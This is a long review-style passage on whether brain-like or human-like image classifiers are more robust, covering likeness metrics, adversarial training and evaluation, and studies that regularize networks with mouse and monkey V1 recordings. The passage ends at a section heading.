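# Does human or brain likeness make AI models more robust?

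## What brain-like, human-like and robust mean

Artificial neural networks sort photographs into categories about as accurately as people do, but they cope much less well with altered images. Changing the pixels in a way no person would notice can make a network label a cat as a truck, and noise or blur that hardly affects people can sharply reduce its accuracy. Since at least 2019, researchers have tested in several ways whether networks become more robust when they process images more as people and other primates do. Nearly all of these experiments concern vision, and most concern naming the object in a still image, so applying their results to language models or to AI systems that act in the world requires further argument.

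Brain likeness is how well a network's internal activity matches, or can predict, activity recorded in a brain. Human likeness includes brain likeness as well as agreement with people's judgments, their errors and what they attend to. Researchers often call all of this "alignment", but in AI safety that word usually means that a system's aims fit human values.

### From pixels to objects

A network receives an image as a list of numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue). An image of the common size of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers. The network passes them through a series of layers, each of which computes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and applies a simple nonlinear function. The numbers a layer produces for an image are the network's representation of the image at that layer. The last layer produces one score per category, and a standard formula converts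 the scores into probabilities. Training adjusts the weights until the right category usually gets the highest probability. Many studies in this field use ImageNet, a collection of labeled images in 1,000 categories, or CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny labeled images in ten categories such as cat, ship and truck.

The primate brain also processes images in stages. Signals from the eye reach the primary visual cortex, or V1, where neurons respond to simple features such as an edge at a particular angle. From there, the pathway for recognizing objects, called the ventral visual stream, runs through V2 and V4 to the inferior temporal cortex, or IT. Neurons in V4 respond to complex curves, and those in IT respond to whole objects and their parts. The review *Convolutional neural networks for vision neuroscience* describes a rough correspondence between these stages and network layers, with early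 layers best predicting activity in V1, middle layers in V4, and late layers in IT. The networks had only learned to label pictures, and *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream* (Gokce and Schrimpf, 2025) points out that nobody had fitted them to brain data.

### Measuring likeness

Neural predictivity is the correlation between recorded neural responses and the responses that a fitted formula predicts from a network's features. Gokce and Schrimpf followed the usual procedure. They used recordings from 88 electrodes in V4 and 168 in IT, made while primates viewed 2,560 images. They ran the same images through a network and used 90 percent of them to fit a linear regression that predicts the recordings from the activity in one layer. Then they predicted the responses to the other 10 percent and correlated the predictions with the recordings. They repeated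 this ten times.

Even a perfect model would not reach a correlation of 1, because a neuron does not respond identically each time the same image appears. Researchers therefore estimate the highest score the noise allows, called the noise ceiling, and divide the model's score by it. A raw correlation of 0.4 under a ceiling of 0.8 becomes 0.5. Human choices have a noise ceiling too. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026), ten people chose between two labels for each of 1,008 images. Predicting each person's choice from the majority of the other nine gave a lower bound on the ceiling of about 86 percent. Including the person's own vote in the majority gave an upper bound of about 88 percent. A model that scored 86 percent would predict a person's choices about as well as other people's choices do.

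A predictivity score depends on how the model is compared with the brain. Researchers have to choose which layer stands for which brain area, and they usually pick the one that fits best. The regression is linear, but *Quantifying the Brain Predictivity of Artificial Neural Networks With Nonlinear Response Mapping* finds no evidence for that assumption. The scores may also be too coarse to tell models apart, since *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026) points to very different models with similar scores.

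Many of the scores in this field come from Brain-Score, a public platform that tests vision models on a long list of benchmarks. In *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, Hoak, Li and McDaniel counted 106. Some are neural, some are behavioral, and some are what the platform calls engineering benchmarks, which include accuracy on noisy, blurred and snowy photographs. An average over the whole list therefore partly measures robustness, and this accounts for part of any correlation between that average and robustness.

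Representational similarity measures how closely two systems agree on which images are alike, without using a fitted formula. A set of 50 images, for example, makes 1,225 pairs. For each pair, researchers compute how similar the two images' representations are inside the network, then do the same with brain recordings or ask people to rate the pair's similarity. The score is the correlation between the two lists of similarities. It can be high even if individual neurons and units respond differently.

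Triplets capture the same information more coarsely. Each triplet is a judgment of whether A is closer to B than to C. The score is the share of triplets on which the network and people agree, and random guessing scores one half. In *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) used both kinds of score to compare 491 vision models with more than 425,000 human similarity judgments.

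Error consistency concerns behavior alone. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced it because two systems can be equally accurate and still stumble over entirely different images. Suppose a person and a network label the same 100 images, and the person gets 80 right and the network 70:

| | Network right | Network wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Person right** | 60 | 20 |
| **Person wrong** | 10 | 10 |

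They match, in the sense of both being right or both being wrong, on 70 images. Two unrelated observers with these accuracies would match by luck on a share of 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62. Error consistency, written κ, is the excess over luck divided by the largest possible excess:

κ = (0.70 − 0.62) / (1 − 0.62) ≈ 0.21

A consistency of 0 means that two observers' errors are unrelated, and 1 means that they fail on exactly the same images. When Geirhos and colleagues compared people with sixteen standard networks, consistency was close to 0 on line drawings and on pictures that combined one object's shape with another's texture. The networks agreed with one another more than people did with each other.

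Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) showed in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* that, for two observers of equal accuracy, κ is the probability that one copies the other's response instead of answering independently. Unequal accuracies limit how high κ can go. In the example above, a network that failed on every image the person failed on would still have a κ of only 0.74, because it also makes ten errors of its own. κ is also noisy: with 400 images, its confidence interval spans about 0.2, roughly the size of the gap that earlier work had found between people and machines. Klein and colleagues conclude that the gap between people and networks is probably real, but that many published differences between networks are not statistically significant.

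These measures do not always agree, so "more human-like" means little until someone says by which of them.

### Kinds of robustness

"Robust" covers at least five abilities. The most exactly defined is resistance to adversarial examples, inputs that someone has changed slightly and on purpose so that a model errs while people see no relevant difference. Let x be an image with correct label y, and f(x) the label that the network gives it. Then x + δ is an adversarial example if

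f(x + δ) ≠ y and ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here δ is the perturbation, ‖δ‖ is its size and ε (epsilon) is the largest size allowed. The most common measure of size, the ℓ∞ norm, is the largest change to any single number in the image. The usual limit for CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255, lets an attacker change every color value by up to 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255.

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the network labels correctly and that no permitted δ can make it mislabel. Nobody can try every δ, so researchers report the share still labeled correctly under the attacks they ran. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) note in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* that this is only an upper bound, since a better attack might lower it. The figure also can't be interpreted without its ε. Reznik and colleagues used ImageNet networks trained to withstand 4/255, whereas Hoak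 and colleagues tested at 1/255 and below because they wanted ordinary models' scores to differ instead of all falling to zero.

Common corruptions are clearly visible degradations, such as noise, blur, fog and compression, that occur without an attacker. The standard test is ImageNet-C, a corrupted version of the ImageNet test pictures.

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it is used on. Researchers test networks trained on photographs with ImageNet-Sketch, which contains black-and-white sketches of the same categories, and ImageNet-R, which includes paintings, toys and statues. A third set, ImageNet-A, contains images that most ImageNet models misclassify. They are called "natural adversarial examples", which is misleading because nobody altered them to fool a model. Good results on ImageNet-A are therefore little evidence that a model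 can resist a deliberate attack.

Learning from few examples is loosely related to robustness. Sucholutsky and Griffiths tested it by fitting a small classifier to each network's unchanged representations, using between 1 and 80 labeled pictures per category from another dataset.

The last ability is failing gracefully, which means making milder errors, such as calling a wolf a dog rather than a bus, and becoming less confident on inputs the system can't handle. Standard networks can do badly at this. Salvatore and colleagues started from random noise and adjusted the pixels step by step until a network assigned a category a probability above 90 percent. For nearly all the networks they examined, the result still looked like noise to a person.

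A network can have one of these abilities without the others, so a gain on blurred photographs is not evidence about attacks.

### Training for robustness, and checking it

The most dependable defense against adversarial examples is adversarial training, in which the network learns from attacks made against it as training goes on. Ordinary training looks for the weights θ that minimize the average loss L, a measure of how wrong the network's outputs are. Adversarial training minimizes the worst loss that an attacker could cause near each image:

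min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f(x + δ), y) ]

The inner maximum is the attack. The usual method, projected gradient descent, computes how the loss changes with each pixel, adjusts the pixels in the direction that raises the loss, brings the result back within the limit ε and repeats. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* that the common ten-step version takes nine times as much computation per update as ordinary training. Their best CIFAR-10 network, a record at the time, correctly labeled 93.7 percent of unaltered images and 73.7 percent of attacked ones.

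Checking such figures is difficult because most attacks rely on gradients, the derivatives of the loss with respect to the pixels. If the gradients are useless, the attack fails and the network appears robust although its weaknesses remain, a problem called gradient masking. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, describe a published CIFAR-10 defense whose output scores were so extreme that the probability of the chosen category rounded to 1 and almost every gradient entry was exactly zero. Dividing all the scores by a constant restored the gradients without changing any of the network's decisions, and the attack began to work. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defenses from a single conference and found that seven relied on this kind of effect.

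Croce and Hein responded with AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that needs no manual tuning. Two are forms of projected gradient descent that set their step size automatically. One maximizes the ordinary loss, and the other maximizes a loss that doesn't change when the network's output scores are rescaled. The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. The fourth, Square Attack, uses only the network's outputs, so gradient masking does not stop it. An image counts as robustly classified only if it survives all four. When they ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published models, robust accuracy was lower than reported for almost all of them, and more than 10 percentage points lower for 13. They proposed it as a minimal test, and it has become the standard one. A claim that a brain-like network resists attack is much weaker if it rests on a single gradient-based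 method.

### What a perfect copy would settle

A network's answer to an adversarial example counts as an error only because people see no relevant change in the input. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) showed that standard datasets contain many patterns that predict the label well but make no sense to people. A network that uses these patterns is doing what its training rewarded, even when people judge its answer wrong.

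A perfect copy of human perception would, by definition, be as robust as human perception, because it would give x and x + δ the same label whenever a person does. This needs no experiment to establish, but it lends little support to experiments on actual networks.

Even the copy would not get a perfect benchmark score, because a limit on pixel changes only roughly reflects what people notice. Bartoldson and colleagues showed three people the 2,629 attacked images that had fooled their best network. They judged 727 of these invalid because the image no longer clearly showed the labeled object or had come to look like something else. Assuming that people would get all the remaining test images right, average human accuracy comes to about 90 percent. This estimate relies on only three people, all members of the research team. More importantly, the attack was aimed at the network, not at people.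 An attacker can't compute gradients through a person's brain but could do so through a digital copy, and might find weaknesses that the original has always had. Reznik and colleagues leave open whether people have such hidden vulnerabilities.

Researchers don't yet know how much robustness a model gains from partial likeness, measured on a limited set of images. The measures themselves give reason for caution, because likeness scores are averages over images that an experimenter picked, while robust accuracy depends on the worst image that an attacker can find near each test picture. Sucholutsky and Griffiths observe that choosing adversarial examples amounts to choosing the inputs on which model and human disagree most. A network could match people closely on 2,560 photographs and still differ from them on many other images that an attacker could use.

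Reznik and colleagues ran a test of this sort on networks that were already robust. They took four adversarially trained ImageNet networks and used an image generator to search for pictures that two of the networks confidently put in different categories. Then they asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. On the pictures made to target it, each network predicted individual choices 48.6 to 51.3 percent of the time, while the majority choice of the other people predicted them at least 85 percent of the time. The average over the four networks had to be 50 percent, because exactly one of the two networks can match a given person on each picture. But a truly human-like network would have done clearly better than the others, and none did. Seventeen other robust networks, which weren't used to make the pictures, give a fairer estimate of the general gap. They agreed with individual people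 67 percent of the time, while people agreed with each other 81 percent of the time. Adversarial training constrains a network only in small neighborhoods around its training images, so it doesn't determine where the boundary between two categories runs elsewhere, and the networks' boundaries differed from people's.

### Three readings of a correlation

If the more human-like networks turn out to be more robust across many networks, likeness might be the cause. Sucholutsky and Griffiths lean toward this view and describe likeness as often sufficient for robustness but not necessary. Salvatore and colleagues go further and treat one kind of likeness as necessary. They estimate that the images a standard CIFAR-10 network confidently assigns to a category vary along about 3,060 of 3,072 possible dimensions, while real photographs of the category vary along about 10 to 20. The images assigned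 to the category therefore fill a region so large that it comes close to every image, which would explain why a small change is enough to move an image into it. Across 18 networks, the more robust ones had smaller regions. This fits their account, but the same pattern would appear if robust training had shrunk the regions.

Making a model more robust may also make it more brain-like or human-like. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) reports that after adversarial training, the pixels that most affect a network's loss line up with features that people find meaningful, whereas in a standard network they look like noise. Two other papers support this with brain data. *Rethinking Brain Decoding with CLIP* (2026) finds that brain scans are easier to map onto the representations of CLIP, an image-and-text network, if CLIP has had adversarial training. In *Beyond Prediction Accuracy*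 (2026), which judges models by how well one brain predicts another, a robust network scored highest among several with the same architecture but different training.

A third property may instead produce both robustness and human-likeness. In *Ecological Vision Hypothesis*, Jang proposes that people are robust because they have spent their lives seeing blur, noise and half-hidden objects, and that networks trained on similar difficulties should become more robust and more human-like together. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) is consistent with this proposal. Another candidate is a preference for coarse detail over fine, which an engineer could build in without brain data.

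A survey of existing networks cannot separate these accounts, no matter how many networks it includes. An experiment can separate them if it raises likeness directly and compares the result with a control that received the same treatment without the biology. For example, the control could get the same penalty during training but with shuffled recordings, or the same amount of blurring with no recordings. If the control gains as much robustness, the brain data did not contribute to the gain.

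## Matching networks to the primary visual cortex of mice and monkeys

The best-studied experiment of this kind is in *Learning From Brains How to Regularize Machines* (Li, Brendel and colleagues, 2019), which trained a network to make its representations more like recordings from mouse V1. The resulting network was more robust to noise and adversarial examples. Later papers repeated the result, extended it to monkeys and tried to explain it. One of them replaced the mouse data with a target computed from pixels and obtained about the same gains.

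### Turning recordings into a training target

Li and colleagues chose mice because genetic tools let researchers record from about 8,000 of their neurons at once. Each mouse had its head held still but could run on a treadmill while it looked at grayscale photographs from ImageNet, each for half a second. In each session, the mouse saw 5,000 photographs once and another 100 ten times.

The researchers used the repeats to measure how noisy each neuron was. For every neuron, they divided the spread of its average responses across photographs (the signal) by the spread of its responses across repeats of the same photograph (the noise). They weighted each neuron by this ratio, so unreliable neurons had little influence.

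Weighting was not enough for the 5,000 photographs that the mouse had seen only once. The researchers therefore trained a small three-layer network to predict each neuron's response from the photograph, the mouse's pupil position and size, and its running speed. From then on, they used these predictions instead of the recordings. For the repeated photographs, similarities computed from the predictions correlated at 0.73 with those from averaged recordings, compared with 0.39 for similarities from single showings.

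Li and colleagues then computed how similarly mouse V1 responds to any two photographs. The predicted responses to a photograph form a list with one number per neuron. The researchers subtracted the average list over all photographs, scaled the result to length 1, and took the dot product of each pair of lists. This cosine similarity, S, is 1 if two photographs produce the same pattern of activity, 0 if the patterns are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. The 5,000 photographs make about 12.5 million pairs, and the researchers averaged each pair's similarity over eight recording sessions.

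They then trained ResNet18, a standard 18-layer image classifier, on a grayscale version of CIFAR-10. The loss had two terms:

L = L_task + α L_sim

L_task is the ordinary classification loss, and α sets how much the second term matters. For a pair of photographs i and j, the second term is

L_sim = [arctanh(S_ij^CNN) − arctanh(S_ij^neural)]²

S^neural is the similarity of two photographs measured in the mouse, and S^CNN is their similarity inside the network. Arctanh stretches the scale near 1 and −1, so errors on very similar or very opposite pairs are penalized more. If the mouse value is 0.99 and the network's is 0.90, the penalty is about 1.4. For values of 0.09 and 0, which are equally far apart, the penalty is only 0.008.

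Because it was not obvious which layer of the network should match V1, Li and colleagues computed similarities at five layers and combined them using weights learned during training. The weights had to be positive and add up to 1. One layer, typically the fifth, usually ended up with all the weight. Each training step used CIFAR-10 pictures for the first term of the loss and pairs of the photographs shown to the mouse for the second. The brain data are used only in training, and the finished network takes a picture and returns a label like any other classifier.

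### What the mouse data added

At the highest level of random noise, the network with the mouse target labeled about 50 percent of pictures correctly, compared with about 20 percent for the same network without the target. The network with the target did slightly worse on clean pictures.

Li and colleagues also trained networks on two other targets. One was the mouse similarities, shuffled so that the same numbers belonged to the wrong pairs. The other came from VGG19, another standard classifier, using a middle layer that earlier work had found to resemble V1. Both made the networks more robust to noise, but less than the mouse target did. Similarities taken straight from the noisy recordings also did not improve robustness as much. The most effective target therefore came from a small artificial network fitted to mouse V1, and the quality of that fit mattered.

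To measure resistance to attack, the researchers looked for the smallest perturbation that changed the network's label for each of 1,000 test pictures. They reported the median size in the ℓ∞ norm and in the ℓ2 norm, which is the Euclidean length of the whole change.

| Training | Median ℓ∞ size | Same, in steps of 1/255 | Median ℓ2 size |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra target | 0.0025 | 0.6 | 0.09 |
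| VGG19 similarities | 0.0028 | 0.7 | 0.11 |
| Shuffled mouse similarities | 0.0030 | 0.8 | 0.11 |
| Mouse similarities | 0.0034 | 0.9 | 0.13 |

The mouse target had the best result in both columns, but the shuffled target produced about half of the gain. The change an attacker had to make to each pixel rose from 0.6 to 0.9 steps out of 255. Li and colleagues cite a median of 0.029, or about 7 steps, for the best adversarially trained network of the time. They point out that adversarial training is aimed at one kind of perturbation, while their own method isn't aimed at attacks at all.

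A meaningless target can help because almost any extra demand during training limits how freely a network can fit its training data, which is called regularization. Federer, Zylberberg and colleagues (2019), in *Improved object recognition using neural networks*, had found something similar with monkeys a few months earlier. They used V1 recordings from three anesthetized monkeys that had viewed 270 natural images, and trained small networks to match the similarities in those recordings while learning CIFAR-100, a set of pictures in 100 categories. These categories form 20 larger groups, such as small mammals, so the researchers could count how often a wrong answer was still in the right group. That share rose from 22.8 percent without a target to 23.9 percent with V1 similarities. It was also 23.9 percent when they shuffled each neuron's responses across images, and 23.7 percent with random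 numbers that had the same mean and variance as the V1 data. Random numbers with a different mean gave 22.6 percent. Accuracy followed much the same pattern, though real V1 data did slightly better. Federer and colleagues concluded that "neural data was not required", only data with similar statistics. They tested accuracy, milder errors and wrong labels in the training set, but not attacks.

### Learning to predict monkey V1

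Safarani, Nix and colleagues (2021), in *Towards robust vision by multi-task learning on monkey visual cortex*, used monkeys, whose vision is closer to ours than mouse vision is. They trained one network both to classify pictures and to predict how strongly individual V1 neurons would respond to them, instead of matching similarities. The two tasks shared the network's early layers, so classification could use whatever those layers learned from predicting the neurons' responses.

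The recordings came from 458 neurons in two awake macaques, which saw about 24,000 grayscale photographs for 120 milliseconds each. As in the mouse study, the researchers first trained a predictive model on the recordings. They used it to predict the neurons' responses to all 100,000 training pictures in Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet with 200 categories and 64-by-64-pixel pictures. They trained a VGG19 network to classify these pictures and reproduce the predicted responses at the same time.

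The test consisted of 14 common corruptions at five levels of severity, none of which the network had seen in training. For each corruption, Safarani and colleagues divided the network's accuracy by that of an ordinary VGG19, and then averaged the 14 ratios:

| Responses the network learned to predict | Robustness score |
|---|---|
| None (ordinary network) | 100% |
| Shuffled predicted responses | 98% |
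| Recorded responses | 109% |
| Predicted responses | 118% |

A score of 118 percent is a relative gain, so if the ordinary network got 20 percent of the pictures right under every corruption, the better one would get about 24 percent. Accuracy improved on 9 of the 14 corruptions, in the groups that cover noise, blur and digital artifacts such as compression. It did not improve on the weather group, which includes snow and fog. On clean pictures, accuracy fell from 49.3 to 46.3 percent.

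Here shuffling removed the whole benefit, which is stronger evidence for the brain data than the mouse study offers. But a shuffled target has no connection to the pictures, so this control can show that the target must describe the images in some sensible way, but not that the description has to come from a brain. Safarani and colleagues also trained a network on corrupted pictures to make it robust, generated artificial "neural responses" from its early layers, and trained a new network to predict those responses while seeing only clean pictures. The new network became nearly as robust as the first, so the method can evidently pass on robustness that did not come from brain data.

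### How large the gains are

Li, Ortega Caro and colleagues (2023), in *Robust deep learning object recognition models rely on low frequency information*, tested both kinds of network again with stronger attacks and a wider set of corruptions. Average accuracy on corrupted pictures was higher with either animal's data, and clean accuracy was slightly lower. For attacks, they reported the perturbation size at which half of the attempts succeed:

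| Network and pictures | Without brain data | With brain data |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, grayscale CIFAR-10, mouse V1 | 1.25/255 | 2.89/255 |
| VGG19, grayscale Tiny ImageNet, monkey V1 | 1.84/255 | 2.46/255 |

The required perturbation more than doubled with the mouse data and grew by a third with the monkey data. The two rows of the table differ in both networks and pictures, so we can't conclude from them that matching mouse V1 improves robustness more than matching monkey V1.

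These attacks were targeted, meaning that each had to produce a specific wrong label chosen in advance. Producing just any wrong label takes a smaller change. This is probably one reason why the changes here are larger than those from 2019, when any wrong label counted.

All of these sizes are well below the usual CIFAR-10 limit of 8/255. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) counts 98 defended networks tested at that limit on *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a leaderboard for comparing defenses. Their average robust accuracy is 53 percent, and the best reaches 75 percent while labeling 93.6 percent of clean pictures correctly. For the mouse-trained network, the smallest successful perturbation averaged 3.09/255, with a standard deviation of 1.61/255. These figures imply that the network could withstand a change of 8/255 on at most about a tenth of its pictures, even if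 the attacker had to produce a preselected wrong label.

*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that changes of 8/255 are unrealistically strong, because even simple detectors can spot them almost perfectly. Smaller attacks may well be the more realistic threat, but the mouse-trained network already fails on about half of its pictures at 3/255.

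### The low-frequency explanation

In 2023, Li and colleagues mainly wanted to find out why brain data helped. Their explanation involves spatial frequency, or how fine the detail in an image is. Any image is a sum of wave patterns, in which broad waves (low frequencies) carry the overall layout and narrow waves (high frequencies) carry fine texture and sharp edges. The researchers proposed that matching V1 makes a network depend more on the broad waves, while noise and adversarial perturbations mostly disturb the narrow ones.

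The results on corruptions fit this proposal. The researchers sorted 15 corruptions by frequency, and the largest gains were on the high-frequency group, which consists of three kinds of pixel noise. Snow, frost and fog belong to the low-frequency group, so the proposal would also explain why Safarani and colleagues found no gain on weather.

A more direct test used hybrid images. Suppose we combine all the waves below some mixing frequency from a picture of a cat with all the waves above it from a picture of a truck. With a very low mixing frequency, the hybrid is almost entirely truck, and a network will label it a truck. As the mixing frequency rises, the hybrid contains more of the cat, until the network is equally likely to give either label. Li and colleagues call this point the reversal frequency. A low value means a little coarse information is enough to decide the label.

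The mouse data lowered the reversal frequency from 0.528 to 0.371, on a scale where 1 is the finest detail the pixels can carry. So the ordinary network would usually classify a hybrid mixed at 0.45 as a truck, while the mouse-trained one would usually classify it as a cat. The monkey data lowered the reversal frequency from 0.426 to 0.376.

If a preference for coarse detail is what protects a network, it should be possible to add that preference without using data from an animal. Li and colleagues tried this with two networks on color CIFAR-10. One had a fixed first layer that blurred each picture with a Gaussian kernel of 1.5 pixels. The other had a layer that used principal component analysis (PCA), a method that finds the directions in which a set of pictures varies most, and kept only the 512 strongest directions. In natural pictures these are mostly low frequencies, so the effect resembles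 blurring. The researchers set both filters so that clean accuracy stayed around 90 percent. Both filters are linear, so an attacker can still use the gradients that pass through them, which makes gradient masking an unlikely explanation for the result.

Both networks became more robust than ordinary ones to attacks and corruptions. Li and colleagues describe this robustness as on par with that of other published methods. They also examined nine downloaded networks that engineers had made robust by adversarial training or by altering the training pictures. All nine relied more on low frequencies than ordinary networks did.

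Blurring helps only up to a point. When the researchers varied the blur kernel on CIFAR-10 from 1 to 3 pixels, the strongest blur reduced accuracy on corrupted pictures because too little was left to recognize. On ImageNet, moderate blur gave better results than weaker or stronger blur. The robust ImageNet networks also lay further from the curve that blurring produced, so frequency explains less about them. Li and colleagues suggest that some of the robust features in larger pictures are not low-frequency.

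Another limit is that a list of frequencies leaves out where fog lies in a picture and how it is shaped, which also matter. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019), networks trained on random noise with exactly the same mix of frequencies as fog got worse at recognizing objects in fog.

The explanation is weaker for the monkey-trained network. Its reversal frequency moved less, and the frequency content of the perturbations needed to fool it hardly changed. The frequency that splits their power in half went from 0.316 to 0.306, compared with a drop from 0.442 to 0.316 for the mouse-trained network. Li and colleagues trace the difference to the animals' eyesight. Mouse V1 neurons prefer about 0.04 cycles per degree of the visual field, and the photographs filled 67.5 degrees. That works out at 2.7 cycles per photograph, so these neurons respond to something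 close to a blurred version of the image. Monkey V1 neurons prefer 2.43 cycles per degree, and the photographs filled 6.7 degrees, which gives 16.3 cycles per photograph, so they respond to finer detail.

Safarani and colleagues had already found signs that their network did more than filter. They reconstructed noisy pictures from activity in the layer shared by its two tasks, limiting the total contrast so that only what the layer was most sensitive to would appear. Then they gave the original noisy pictures the same frequency content as the reconstructions. If the layer had only been filtering, the two versions should have looked alike. But the reconstructions had less background noise and clearer edges, and put more of their contrast on the parts of the scene that a separate model predicted people would look at. The researchers stress that this correlates with robustness but may not cause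 it.

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, reach a more skeptical conclusion from networks guided by human brain scans, mostly of areas beyond V1. They pushed other networks toward low frequencies by scrambling all other frequencies in some of the training pictures. These networks changed their use of frequencies much more than the brain-guided ones had, but became only modestly more robust. A shift to low frequencies may therefore explain much of the robustness gained from mouse V1 but little of that gained from human brain scans.

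### Replacing the mouse with pixels

If mouse V1 contributes little more than coarse layout, a much simpler measure of similarity might work as well. In *Pixel-Based Similarities as an Alternative to Neural Data* (2024, since revised), Attias, Pehlevan and Obeid compared the mouse similarities with similarities computed directly from the photographs. They treated each photograph as a list of pixel values, subtracted the mean, scaled the list to length 1 and took dot products, as Li and colleagues had done with neural responses. Across all pairs of photographs, the two sets of similarities had a correlation of 0.83.

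Pixel similarity depends mostly on coarse layout, because natural photographs have most of their contrast at low spatial frequencies. Two pictures with a bright upper half and a dark lower half count as similar even if one shows a ship and the other a horse.

Attias and colleagues then repeated the 2019 experiment with the same network and loss, but used pixel similarities instead of the mouse's. This reproduced only some of the gains. The network became more robust to Gaussian noise and to the Boundary Attack, which starts from a large perturbation and shrinks it step by step while keeping the image misclassified. It did not become more robust to perturbations computed on an ordinary network and transferred to it.

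The version that worked used a threshold, Th, which they usually set at 0.8:

- if the pixel similarity is above Th, the target is 1;
- if it is below −Th, the target is −1;
- if it is anywhere in between, the target is 0.

Two photographs with a pixel similarity of 0.85 get a target of 1, and two with a similarity of 0.5 get a target of 0. (In practice the targets are slightly less extreme than 1 and −1, where arctanh would be infinite.) The network learns to give nearly identical pictures the same representation and to keep all others unrelated. Attias and colleagues interpret this as teaching the network to treat very similar pictures as small perturbations of one another, which is close to what robustness means.

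With this target, the network was as robust as the mouse-trained one to Gaussian noise, the transferred perturbations and the Boundary Attack. Both networks relied more on low frequencies and improved most on high-frequency corruptions. As few as 100 photographs gave a clear benefit, and they could come from the classification dataset.

The pixel target and the mouse target also both failed to give useful protection against an attack called SimBA. SimBA changes an image in small steps, each along a single pixel or wave pattern, and keeps a change if the network's confidence in the right label falls. The shared failure strengthens the case that the two targets work in the same way. It also shows how narrow the protection is, since SimBA is a simple attack that uses only the network's output scores, not its gradients.

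The evidence that the two targets match has weaknesses. Attias and colleagues ran only attacks that have no access to the network's gradients, so they did not compare the two under the strongest attacks, such as those in AutoAttack. By default they ran the Boundary Attack for 50 steps, compared with 10,000 in their frequency analysis, and a short run can stop well before it finds the smallest perturbation. They also chose the threshold partly by checking which values improved robustness, but did not tune the mouse similarities this way. Mouse data were still not needed in the tests they ran, but a difference could appear under stronger attacks.

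### Whether the recordings were useful anyway

Supporters of the approach can reply that the mouse data were valuable because they pointed to a useful principle. Li and colleagues already hoped for this in 2019, when they wrote that the most important question was which aspects of the neural representation help, and that an answer would let them train robust networks without large-scale recordings. Attias and colleagues similarly present their own method as a brain-inspired loss that no longer requires neural recordings.

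The reply is a fair account of the history. The idea of comparing two systems by their pairwise similarities comes from neuroscience, and Attias and colleagues arrived at their target by examining what the mouse similarities contained. But researchers could also have found the principle without mice. Li and colleagues cite earlier work in which PCA filtering made networks harder to attack, and *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, published in the same year as the mouse experiment, linked robustness to frequency without brain data.

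In *How Much is Brain Data Worth for Machine Learning?*, Lewis, Schwab and Pitkow (2026) help explain when recordings could offer more than this. Pitkow is also the senior author of the 2023 frequency paper, and the three researchers accept that the gains in this field may reflect generic effects such as added noise or the removal of high frequencies. They analyze a deliberately simple case in which the brain's responses and the correct answers are both linear functions of the input, plus noise. The learner first uses the recordings to estimate which features of the input the brain responds to, and is then penalized for using any others.

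The authors measure the worth of the recordings in labeled examples. If n_B is the number of brain samples and n_T the number of labeled examples, the exchange rate ρ is defined by

error(n_B, n_T) = error(0, n_T + ρ n_B)

With ρ = 0.5, for example, 1,000 brain samples would help as much as 500 extra labels. The rate falls as recordings accumulate, and their total benefit has a limit proportional to 1/m², where m measures how much of the task depends on features that the recordings miss. Halving m quadruples this limit. Even recordings unrelated to the task bring a small benefit, which is consistent with the shuffled-target results.

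With plenty of data, the whole benefit in this model comes from features the brain does not respond to, because the learner can use the recordings to work out what to ignore. For mouse V1, these features are largely fine detail, which a blur filter removes with almost no effort. Recordings would be much more useful if they revealed something to ignore that nobody had thought of. Lewis and colleagues conclude that collecting brain data for this purpose is worthwhile only under narrow conditions, and then only in small amounts. Real brains and networks are far from linear, so the formulas can indicate what matters but can't predict the gain in an actual experiment.

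The evidence that V1 likeness itself made the network robust is weak for the mouse. The gains were small beside those from adversarial training, a shuffled target produced about half of the 2019 gain against attacks, and a target made from pixels matched the mouse data wherever Attias and colleagues compared the two. The monkey result is less settled, because Attias and colleagues repeated only the mouse experiment, and Safarani and colleagues' shuffled responses rule out much less than a pixel target would. A network that learned to predict the output of simple edge detectors might gain as much robustness as one that learned to predict monkey neurons. If it gained less, that would be much better evidence that the brain data itself helps than any from the mouse experiments.

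## Guiding networks with recordings from higher visual areas

Simple comparisons of pixels could replace the recordings from mouse V1, but they can't replicate how later areas of the ventral stream respond in much the same way to different views of an object. *Leveraging the Human Ventral Visual Stream to Improve Neural Network Robustness* (Shao, Ma and colleagues, 2024) makes the strongest case that recordings from these later areas help. The researchers trained seven networks, each with brain scans from a different visual area, and found that later areas generally protected better against attacks.

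The experiment tests a theory of how the brain recognizes objects. All the pictures of a llama, from every angle and distance, form a continuous surface, called a manifold, in the space of possible images. When images are represented as pixels, this surface is tangled with those of other animals. According to the theory, each stage of the ventral stream untangles the surfaces further, until a flat boundary can separate them. Once the surfaces are far apart, a slight change to a picture can't easily move it across a boundary. If robustness builds up in this way, guiding a network with recordings from later areas should make it more robust than using recordings from earlier ones.

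### From brain scans to training targets

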